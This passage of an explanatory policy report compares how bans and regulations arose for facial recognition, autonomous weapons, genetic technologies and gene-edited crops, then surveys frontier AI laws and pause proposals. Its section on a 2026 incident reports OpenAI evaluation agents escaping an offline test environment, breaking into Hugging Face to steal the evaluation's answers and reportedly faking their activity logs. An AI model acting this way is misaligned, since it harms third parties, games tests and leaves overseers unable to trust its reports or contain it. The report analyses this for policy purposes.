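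In June, MEPs from the Greens, the Socialists and the Left tried to restore the patent ban and the labels. Amendments at that stage need 361 votes, a majority of all 720 members, and none passed. Meunier (2026), in *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg*, says that some lost very narrowly and notes that the 2024 elections had changed the Parliament's membership. The high threshold does not explain every defeat, since an amendment to the article on checking category 1 plants lost by 269 votes to 357 (HowTheyVote.eu, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). The European People's Party cast 143 of the votes against it, and two groups further right cast another 118. On 17 June the Parliament approved the Council's text unchanged.

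Members who disliked patents may have given way to avoid reopening the talks. The new category also made it easier to support looser rules without seeming to support GM crops. Silvia Sardone, speaking for the right-wing Patriots group, said its members remained opposed to GM organisms but that NGTs were "entirely different". They could not have drawn that distinction if the bill had abolished the old licence.

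The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but edited plants remain under the old rules until 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. The articles on patent guidance, the code of conduct and the expert group on patents already apply. In September a coalition of breeders, farmers and food businesses challenged the regulation in the EU's courts. The judges may dismiss the case without considering its substance, because private parties can challenge an EU legislative act only if it concerns them directly and individually.

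### England's shorter route

Because England was outside the EU, it could change its rules with only an act of the British Parliament. The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act of 2023 exempts a plant from the GM rules if its changes could have come about through traditional breeding, and it sets no numerical limit on edits. Regulations implementing the act for plants took effect in late 2025 and do not require labels on seed or food. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland kept the old rules.

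Ministers pressed ahead partly to gain a "first mover competitive advantage", in the words of the High Court's June 2026 judgment (quoted in Bosse, 2026, *EU Parliament rejects last-minute patent amendments and passes NGT Regulation*). The campaign group Beyond GM had brought the case against the government. The judge rejected three of its arguments but found the decision against compulsory labels irrational. Officials had told the minister that he could require labels only on seed, but the 2023 act let him require them on any precision-bred product.

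Weeks later the government again decided not to require labels, according to GMWatch's *Court papers reveal Defra’s secret bid*. *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing* (Case, 2026) reported that the court was due to consider in November whether to quash the regulations. Britain is also negotiating a food-trade agreement under which it would follow EU rules. It wants an exemption for gene editing, according to *High Court ruling on gene editing puts SPS deal at risk* (Clarke, 2026). Without one, England could have to adopt the EU's seed labels and patent disclosures, and might have to put its edited crops back under the old licence until July 2028.

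## What decided between a ban and regulation in these six cases

The EU has loosened its rules on gene-edited wheat, while many governments forbid gene-edited babies. Police can use facial recognition in New Orleans but not in Boston. The technology alone can't explain these differences, but seven features of the legislative fights might.

| | Live facial recognition, EU | Facial recognition, US cities and states | Autonomous weapons | Recombinant DNA | Heritable genome editing | Gene-edited crops, EU |
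|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could block a decision? | A majority of Parliament, or a few large governments | A council majority or mayor; state legislators and governors | Any member state | Nobody for the pause; leaders in Congress for the bills | In the US, either chamber or the president | A majority of Parliament, or a few large governments |
| Did the state want to use it? | Yes, for police | Yes, in many places | Yes, for armies | No | No | No |
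| Was it already in use? | By some forces | In some places | Not in 2013; yes by 2026 | In a few laboratories | Three children in China | Outside Europe |
| How sharp was the definition? | Sharp for "live", loose for some purposes | Sharp, but at first too wide | None agreed until September 2026 | Sharp: two kinds of experiment | Sharp, except for mitochondrial donation | Sharp on paper, but no test detects the method |
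| Was there a shocking event? | No | Wrongful arrests; a rise in homicides | Reports of battlefield use | No | Edited babies in 2018 | No |
| What did industry and researchers want? | Industry: no bans | Large firms paused sales; specialists lobbied for use | Some academics wanted a ban | A pause, then rules, then looser rules | Most: no pregnancies yet; a few start-ups: permission | Seed firms: looser rules; organic growers: strict ones |
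| Could supporters of a ban go elsewhere? | To national parliaments | To states and Congress | To a separate treaty | To city councils and Congress | They had little need to | To the EU's courts |
| Result | Ban with exceptions | Lasting bans in some cities, conditions elsewhere | No ban; drafting until 2028 | Seven-month pause, then conditions on grants | Bans in most countries with rules | Most plants exempt from 2028 |

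### Who would lose a working tool

Police who already relied on facial recognition nearly always kept it, as did armies that already relied on weapons that choose their own targets. Lawmakers either wrote exceptions or conditions for them or never passed a ban. Minneapolis, whose facial recognition ban has held, is the clearest counterexample.

No government wanted edited babies or edited wheat for its own use, and the outcomes in those cases ranged from prison sentences to a near-complete exemption. So a ban is unlikely to cover uses the state wants for itself, but the state's lack of interest in a technology doesn't make a ban likely.

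The AI Act allows a closer test, because the same negotiators dealt with several practices at once. They banned emotion recognition at work and in schools but let the police keep it. The surveillance industry wanted every technology and practice to stay "on the table", as EDRi puts it, so companies lost a market that no police force needed. Biometric Update's *Incoming German gov backs EU ban on AI public facial recognition* reports that the German coalition formed after the 2021 election supported a ban on remote biometric recognition in public places, when pilot schemes had already run in several EU countries. Germany is the EU's most populous state, but its support did not keep the exceptions out.

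Existing use of a technology helps protect it from a ban only if the users can press their case with lawmakers. Gene editing had already been used on the children He Jiankui edited, but China responded with a harsher law. Police chiefs, and livestock farmers who needed GM soya, were in a better position to object. People who have never used a technology can also win if lawmakers know who they are. British families with mitochondrial disease won this way, but American families did not.

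The outcomes only loosely match what companies and researchers wanted. Molecular biologists got the pause they asked for in 1974 and most of the loosening they wanted later. Thirty agri-food organisations welcomed the crop law in June 2026, after more than eight years of negotiation, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). But seed companies had wanted looser rules for much longer than that, and for most of that time they didn't get them. Requests for restraint from the people who would be restrained seem to have more influence. The biologists made such a request in 1974, as did the gene and cell therapy companies that called for a moratorium on edited babies in 2025. When the leading practitioners accept a limit, few people with influence are left to argue against it.

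### Deadlock keeps the rule already in force

When the two sides deadlocked, the existing rule stayed in force. The number of people who could block a decision does not separate the bans from the regulations. Any member state could stop a treaty mandate on autonomous weapons, and the weapons stayed lawful. Either chamber of Congress can stop the removal of the embryo rider, and embryo trials stayed blocked. The failed bills on recombinant DNA left companies free of federal rules, and edited crops stayed under the old licence while the Council was short of a majority.

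Contrary to that logic, two new bans got through systems with many blockers, both as part of larger laws. Congress put the embryo rider into a law that funds part of the government, and the EU put its ban on live scanning into a law that most of the ban's opponents wanted for other reasons. The stand-alone bill for a federal moratorium on facial recognition has never reached a vote. But a larger bill does not guarantee success, since the near-ban in the Massachusetts police reform bill did not survive the governor's objections.

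Supporters of a ban can also take their proposal somewhere fewer groups can block it. There they usually get a stricter rule that binds fewer people, as with the landmine treaty and the American city bans. Opponents also look elsewhere, as San Francisco's police and the embryo-editing companies did. Nearly every group had this option, so it does more to explain how far a ban reaches than whether lawmakers choose one.

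### Definitions and shocks help either side

A Hoover Institution analysis lists four obstacles to regulating AI under international law: unclear definitions, civilian uses of the same technology, rivalry between states, and the difficulty of verifying compliance. In the talks on autonomous weapons, the lack of a definition was at most part of the problem. The experts agreed on a definition in September 2026, but in November the conference still could not agree to negotiate.

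Precise wording also helps people who want to loosen a rule. The European Parliament's press release on the crop law, reprinted in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, describes the reform as a shift towards regulating plants by their final genetic make-up rather than by how breeders made them. Lawmakers first had to set how many edits they would allow. British ministers similarly allowed mitochondrial donation by defining "genetic modification" in a way that excluded it.

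Shocking events explain the outcomes least well. The birth of gene-edited babies in 2018 led China to create a criminal offence and helped persuade a House committee to restore a ban it had nearly dropped. But reports that armies already use autonomous weapons have produced no new restriction. In American cities, wrongful arrests led to stricter rules on facial recognition, while rising homicides in the same few years helped end the ban in New Orleans. The biologists who halted experiments in 1974 did so without an accident to prompt them.

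The effect of a shock may depend on who will defend those responsible. He Jiankui had broken with his profession, and nobody with influence spoke up for him, whereas an army that uses a new weapon in wartime has its government's support.

### Five recurring compromises

Negotiators in different decades and countries settled on much the same devices.

- A ban with listed exceptions. Britain's embryology law has one, for mitochondrial disease.
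- A weaker rule for the harder half. The AI Act is looser on recordings than on live scanning. Zulehner (2024) finds that most facial recognition falls into the high-risk class and that the ban is less strict than it first appears, though she considers the Act a substantial framework all the same.
- A choice for lower governments. The EU's 2015 opt-out for GM crops is an example.
- An expiry date. California put one on its body-camera ban.
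- Agreement on a text without agreement on its legal force. The 2026 review conference on autonomous weapons ended this way.

The Geneva compromise took shape over two days. Løvold (2026), who openly supports a treaty, reconstructs the process from the drafts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The week began with a proposal, backed by a clear majority, to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all of its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. A new draft on Friday afternoon proposed a "framework protocol", a term that almost nobody in the room could explain. Supporters then accepted an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with a presumption that it would be a protocol, and then an instrument with some binding and some non-binding parts.

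By two in the morning the majority had dropped any statement of whether the instrument would be binding, but the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow that would allow negotiations of any kind. By half past three the majority had given up both phrases.

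All five devices postpone part of the dispute, and their details determine which side must win later to get its way. For example, the AI Act and the 2015 crop rules both leave a choice to national governments, but a government's inaction favours the ban under the AI Act and the growers under the crop rules.

Drafters can also leave out the hardest subject. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) reports that the EU still has no pathway for edited farm animals and microorganisms. The Asilomar scientists similarly set aside the alteration of human heredity. Their 1974 pause needed none of the five devices because nobody had to vote on it.

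### Coalitions and what they will trade

The advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith devised in the 1980s, is a political science theory of why such bargains take the form they do. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) explain in *The advocacy coalition framework* that people trying to influence a policy form a few coalitions, whose members share beliefs and coordinate what they do, often for a decade or more. These coalitions can include officials, scientists and journalists as well as lobbyists.

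A coalition's beliefs come in three layers. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how far to trust the state. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one subject, for example whether police should scan crowds. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as how long a prison sentence an offence must carry before police may scan for a suspect. The framework predicts that a coalition will give up details before it admits a weakness in its policy core beliefs.

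This describes much of the bargaining well. The trilogue on live scanning spent a long time on lists of crimes and sentence lengths. The Patriots group in the European Parliament likewise accepted edited crops while still opposing GM ones. It fits the last night in Geneva less well, when the majority gave up the binding force of the text, which was central to its case. Supporters would answer that they only postponed the question.

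According to the framework, major policy change requires at least one of four things: an event outside the field, an event inside it, learning, or a negotiated agreement. None is sufficient by itself, which is consistent with the mixed record of shocks.

Opponents should be most likely to learn from each other in a respected forum run by professional norms, and on questions about nature, which people can test with controlled experiments. The 1977 Falmouth meeting on *E. coli* closely fits this description. The weapons experts in Geneva also met for years as specialists, but they answered to governments, and findings about what a weapon can do are also information about a rival's army.

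Weible and Nohrstedt's account of negotiated agreements fits Geneva better. They think the most important condition is a "hurting stalemate", in which both coalitions find the status quo unacceptable and neither has another venue. Neither side was in that position in November 2026, because Russia and the United States could accept having no treaty, and the treaty's supporters could at least threaten to negotiate elsewhere.

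The framework also predicts a "devil shift", in which opponents exaggerate each other's power and malice. Amnesty International's reaction to the AI Act deal may be an example. The group accused the EU's institutions of in effect having "greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance" in all 27 member states, although the exceptions for police apply only in countries that pass their own law.

The framework is less useful for explaining deadlock. It includes norms of consensus among the conditions that shape coalitions, but its hypotheses about policy change do not cover which rule stays in force when talks fail. It also predicts that government agencies will take more moderate positions than their allies outside government. That fits the NIH, but it is doubtful for an interior ministry or an army that wants to use the technology itself.

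The theory is hard to refute because its four routes to change cover nearly anything that might happen. A researcher could attribute Virginia's reversal on facial recognition to learning, rising crime or a bargain with the new Republican majority in the House. Fullerton, Heikkila and colleagues observe in *The Antecedents and Evolution of Policy Change* that most studies of policy change in this tradition describe one case and confirm one or more of the four routes. Weible and Nohrstedt concede that theory explains little about how a coalition exploits an opening.

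### Why campaigners chose killer robots

The advocacy coalition framework starts with a fight already under way. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked why some fights start at all. She compared landmines and blinding lasers, which campaigners had taken up and governments had banned, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which had no serious campaign against them at the time. She argued that a few well-connected organisations, such as the ICRC and Human Rights Watch, in effect decide which issues the rest take up.

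Autonomous weapons soon became a test of Carpenter's explanation, because campaigners took up the issue after neglecting it. Academics had warned about the weapons since 2004, but disarmament groups ignored them for seven years. Carpenter reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that one campaigner said in 2009, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." In late 2011 the ICRC's president raised the ethical issues in a speech, and in 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a ban. Nine well-known organisations joined a steering committee within a month. The weapons still did not exist in the form that campaigners feared, so endorsement by the leading groups explains the timing better than technological change does.

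The leading advocacy groups consider the weapon itself. In focus groups for *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), practitioners named five sets of factors that influence which issues they adopt. When they assessed particular issues, they mostly cited the issue's attributes and the relations between organisations in their network.

The theory helps explain an oddity that Carpenter describes in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. Campaigners targeted a weapon that did not yet exist rather than depleted uranium, which people already blamed for harming thousands, or piloted drones, which the public already knew about. The theory also suggests that the seven years of neglect hurt the chances of a ban. Bans seem easiest when armies would give up only plans, and some of that time passed before anyone with influence asked for a ban.

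But Carpenter's theory doesn't explain what happens once lawmaking starts. Leading organisations have backed the campaign against autonomous weapons for about 14 years, and there is still no treaty. The theory also fits the genetic cases poorly. The scientists doing the work raised the alarm over recombinant DNA, and many countries banned gene-edited babies before editing was practical, without a comparable international campaign. Outside weapons, the nearest parallel to these organisations is the ACLU, whose model ordinance helped councils that might otherwise never have taken up facial recognition.

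### What six cases cannot prove

A sample made up only of public controversies leaves out subjects that campaigners have mostly passed over. Carpenter's examples include fuel-air explosives and "pain weapons."

Six cases are too few to isolate one cause among seven factors. Even if each factor had only two values, there would be 128 possible combinations, and six cases can cover at most six. The state wanted the technology in the surveillance and weapons cases but in none of the genetic ones, so the effect of its interest is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between weapons or cameras and biology.

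The judgments behind the comparison are also open to dispute, since anyone who makes them already knows how each fight ended. Someone who thinks shocks decide these fights could count the 2018 court ruling on edited crops as one. And the results on autonomous weapons and edited crops are not final.

The Hoover Institution analysis credits international inspectors with much of the Chemical Weapons Convention's strength, but none of the six rules provides for them. The cases therefore cannot show whether inspection would have made Russia or the United States more willing to accept limits on autonomous weapons.

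Comparisons within a single case are better evidence because fewer other things differ. The different fates of San Francisco's two surveillance rules and the EU's split decision on emotion recognition support the view that bans hold best when the people they bind lose little by complying. The contrast between Britain and the United States over mitochondrial donation suggests that it also matters whether a regulator is ready to issue licences.

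## Frontier AI laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois

When lawmakers began writing rules for the most capable AI models in 2023, no government had an authority that could license AI models. None of the four laws passed since then creates one. Companies in the EU, California, New York and Illinois can train and release a model without permission. The largest developers must instead plan for severe risks, disclose some of those plans and report certain accidents. In all but Illinois, lawmakers first sought stricter rules.

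### The EU's two tiers

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated particular uses of AI, such as live facial recognition. It barely covered general-purpose models, which can draft contracts or write computer viruses. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for "foundation models" to its June 2023 text. Developers would have had to register each model in an EU database, consult independent experts, and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. These duties would have applied to models of every size, including free ones.

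In November 2023, with the trilogue nearly over, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper against binding rules for models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. Two young companies, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, hoped to compete with the American developers, and both had lobbied for lighter rules. The three countries have nearly half of the EU's population, so with one more ally they could have blocked the whole Act.

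The compromise divided models into two tiers. Developers of any general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Unless the model is open-source, they must also document it and give information about it to the firms that build on it. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also put a model in this tier on other grounds, such as its test results or its number of business users. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft.

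The EU kept self-regulation in the form of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

The duties took effect in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order changes or take the model off the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold but need not wait for an answer. The Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, which could make it hard for the Commission to act on accidents inside a laboratory.

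### SB 1047 in California

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Early drafts came closer to requiring a licence than any law passed since, although developers would have assessed their own models. Before training a model, a developer would have had to rule out hazardous capabilities, with a margin for safety. A developer that could not do so would have had to be able to shut the model down and, in the draft recorded by the California Legislature, certify its compliance to a new state office every year under penalty of perjury.

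This put the burden of proof on developers before the model existed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed deleting that test. In August 2024, partly on Anthropic's advice, legislators also dropped the perjury clause and the new office, and limited the state's power to seek penalties before harm occurred.

The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Its main clauses were these:

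- **Shutdown.** Before training began, a developer had to be able to halt the training and every copy of the model under its control. Copies that other people had downloaded did not count, which mattered to companies that release their models openly.
- **Duty of care.** A developer had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to write, publish and follow a safety protocol with tests for that risk. It could not release a model that posed such a risk.
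- **Audits.** From January 2026 an independent auditor would check compliance every year.
- **A state agency.** A Board of Frontier Models would approve yearly regulations, including changes to the computing threshold.
- **Cloud providers.** Firms renting out enough computing power to train such a model had to ask whether the customer planned to do so.

The ban on release was conditional. The developer would have judged first whether the condition applied, and the state would then have had to show that this judgment was unreasonable.

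Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the bill's opponents, and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters. AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Eight California members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local.

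Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous, while the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He also wanted rules that were based on evidence and could keep pace with the technology.

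Newsom's point about size is fair, because a compute threshold measures how much computation a developer used and only roughly indicates what the model can do. His point about keeping pace is weaker, since the bill would have let the state update the threshold from 2027. A year later, he signed a law that uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and doesn't let an agency change it.

### What SB 53 kept

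After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group led by Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment think tank, and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". The group argued that AI developers know the most about their own products, as tobacco companies did when they hid what they knew about smoking.

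Wiener began 2025 with a modest bill, SB 53, and in July added disclosure duties that drew on the group's advice, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysis lists the amendments made in September to meet opponents' concerns. They removed the audits due from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited the full duties to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, up from $100 million. They also made several kinds of incident reportable only if they caused harm.

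| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | Dropped |
| Standard of safety | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Whatever the developer's own published framework promises |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Dropped; developers describe how they use outside testers |
| State agency | Board that approves regulations | Dropped; a department advises the legislature on definitions |
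| Checks by cloud providers | Required | Dropped |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general | To the state's emergency office, within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Protected, including contractors' staff | Protected, but only employees who work on safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

For a model with $100 million of training compute, SB 1047's first penalty could have reached $10 million.

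Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property in one incident. It must also follow the framework, publish a report with each new model, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. But the law sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a company that promises little can comply easily.

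Anthropic supported the bill, and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed it. OpenAI also opposed it but later changed its mind. The new duties required little new work from the leading companies, since several had already published such frameworks voluntarily. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the bill and quotes Newsom's own remark that it "does a little, not enough". The group's main complaint is that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on journalists and whistleblowers.

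SB 53 also bars cities from regulating frontier models. San Francisco, which passed the first American ban on police facial recognition, therefore cannot write its own safety rules for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based there.

### New York passes one text and signs another

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. It contained the same conditional ban as SB 1047, barring large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

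Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after the sponsors agreed to replace most of the text with language modelled on SB 53. The new text dropped the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much shorter than California's, and created a state office that can write further rules. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature had supported the strict version but the governor had not, much as a governor's objections had stopped a near-ban on police facial recognition in Massachusetts.

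### Illinois adds an audit

The Illinois House passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with a frontier AI law and the first to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

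OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). TechNet, an industry association, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards. But the audit is fairly narrow and checks whether a company has followed its own framework. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped to shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could pass the audit and still release something dangerous.

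In the text the Senate passed, one clause of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in effect creates a register of large developers, though it resembles a licensing requirement. It bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the agency cannot refuse it on safety grounds. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

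Illinois's filing requirement and whistleblower protections start on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm thinks California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard, since developers will not build separate models for each state. Congress could still displace these laws.

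| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with over $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California |
| Main duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | As in California | As in California |
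| Deadline for incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can check | The Commission, by testing the model | Nobody routinely | A state office with power to make rules | An independent auditor, yearly |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
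| Permission before training or release | No | No | No | No |

All three state laws also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None lets the state take a model off the market, as the European Commission can. The EU's training-compute threshold is a tenth of theirs, so its duties apply to more models.

### A first test of SB 53

SB 53 is the only one of the state laws whose main duties already apply. Its first serious test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of two models in an environment cut off from the internet. AI agents built on the models used an unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models, to steal the answers to the evaluation. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped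 the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own evaluation.

California's emergency office told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why that reading is at least arguable. All three states use the same four categories of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, so even the theft of a dangerous model need not be reported until somebody is hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

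Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, but the state would still have to accept that the attack showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

Wiener is probably right that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, and the critical failure of technical controls, even if no one was injured. OpenAI could still have argued that the attack did not "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm. Annual audits would also have begun six months earlier, though it is unclear whether an auditor would have noticed the weakness in the test environment.

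Most of what the public knows about the attack comes from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to admit. The investigators agreed to examine only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or response. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law makes compliance difficult to check. It exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027, according to CalMatters (2025). The state's attorney general has opened an investigation into the attack.

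OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Supporters of transparency rules also want better incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report co-written by Cuéllar, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument for transparency depends on the evidence reaching the government, which the law did not ensure in this case.

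On 3 September 2026 the lead sponsors of the three state laws, Wiener, Bores, Gounardes and two Illinois legislators, called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once. None of the three laws requires such a framework. Under the proposal, made in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, the companies would jointly negotiate a framework that outsiders could verify and that would hold back development until safety work had overtaken the race for more capable systems. The sponsors said this was no substitute for legislation, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Wiener has not called for a complete pause, and told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" because anyone can already download capable models.

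## Proposals to pause frontier AI or ban superintelligence

None of the four frontier AI laws lets a government stop a company from training a model. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have wanted someone to have that power, or companies to stop voluntarily. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence.

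The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders uses "superintelligence" in its usual sense, AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. Donald Trump now uses the word for all AI because he says "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). To people who have adopted his usage, a ban on superintelligence sounds like a ban on all AI, including chatbots.

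### What each call asked for

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the first widely signed call for a pause in March 2023. Its open letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months and use the time to write shared safety rules. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it. No leading developer announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company that summer.

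Two calls in 2025 dropped the six-month limit. In September more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", uses and behaviours of AI that no country would allow. In October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, signed it.

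| Call | What should stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Red lines, September 2025 | Uses and behaviours that governments would choose | No end date |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | After broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support |
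| Data-centre bill, March 2026 | Building and upgrading AI data centres | When a new law expressly allows it |
| Anthropic's call, June 2026 | Nothing yet; it wants a way for developers to pause together | Not applicable |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence for good; advanced AI for a time | For advanced AI, when a new department has staff and rules |

The October 2025 statement is worded as a prohibition but is a moratorium with two conditions, and it doesn't specify who would certify that either has been met. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), like the federal facial recognition bill, is a ban despite its temporary-sounding name. Sanders introduced it on 25 March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York sponsored it in the House. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and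 AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, ending the moratorium requires a safety law that "expressly terminates the moratorium". If Congress passed a thorough safety law without that wording, construction would remain illegal.

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a mechanism for pausing, which can exist for years without anyone using it. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of AI companies, and the framework that the sponsors of the state AI laws asked for on 3 September are proposals of the same kind. These proposals start from the fact that a company that stops alone loses ground to those that carry on. To stop together, companies would need an agreed trigger and some way to detect cheating. In the United States they would probably also need government approval, because competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law.

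*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, lists promises that three AI companies had already made to stop development unilaterally. Meta had said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their technology outran their ability to run it safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Each company decides for itself whether the condition in its promise has been met. Sanders and Casar present their bill as a way to hold the companies to their word.

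### The July 2026 breach

Calls for a pause rested mostly on forecasts until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Sanders's office says there were more than 1,000 agents and that they sent each other tens of thousands of messages. A lower count of about 700 may cover only the agents that took part in the attack itself.

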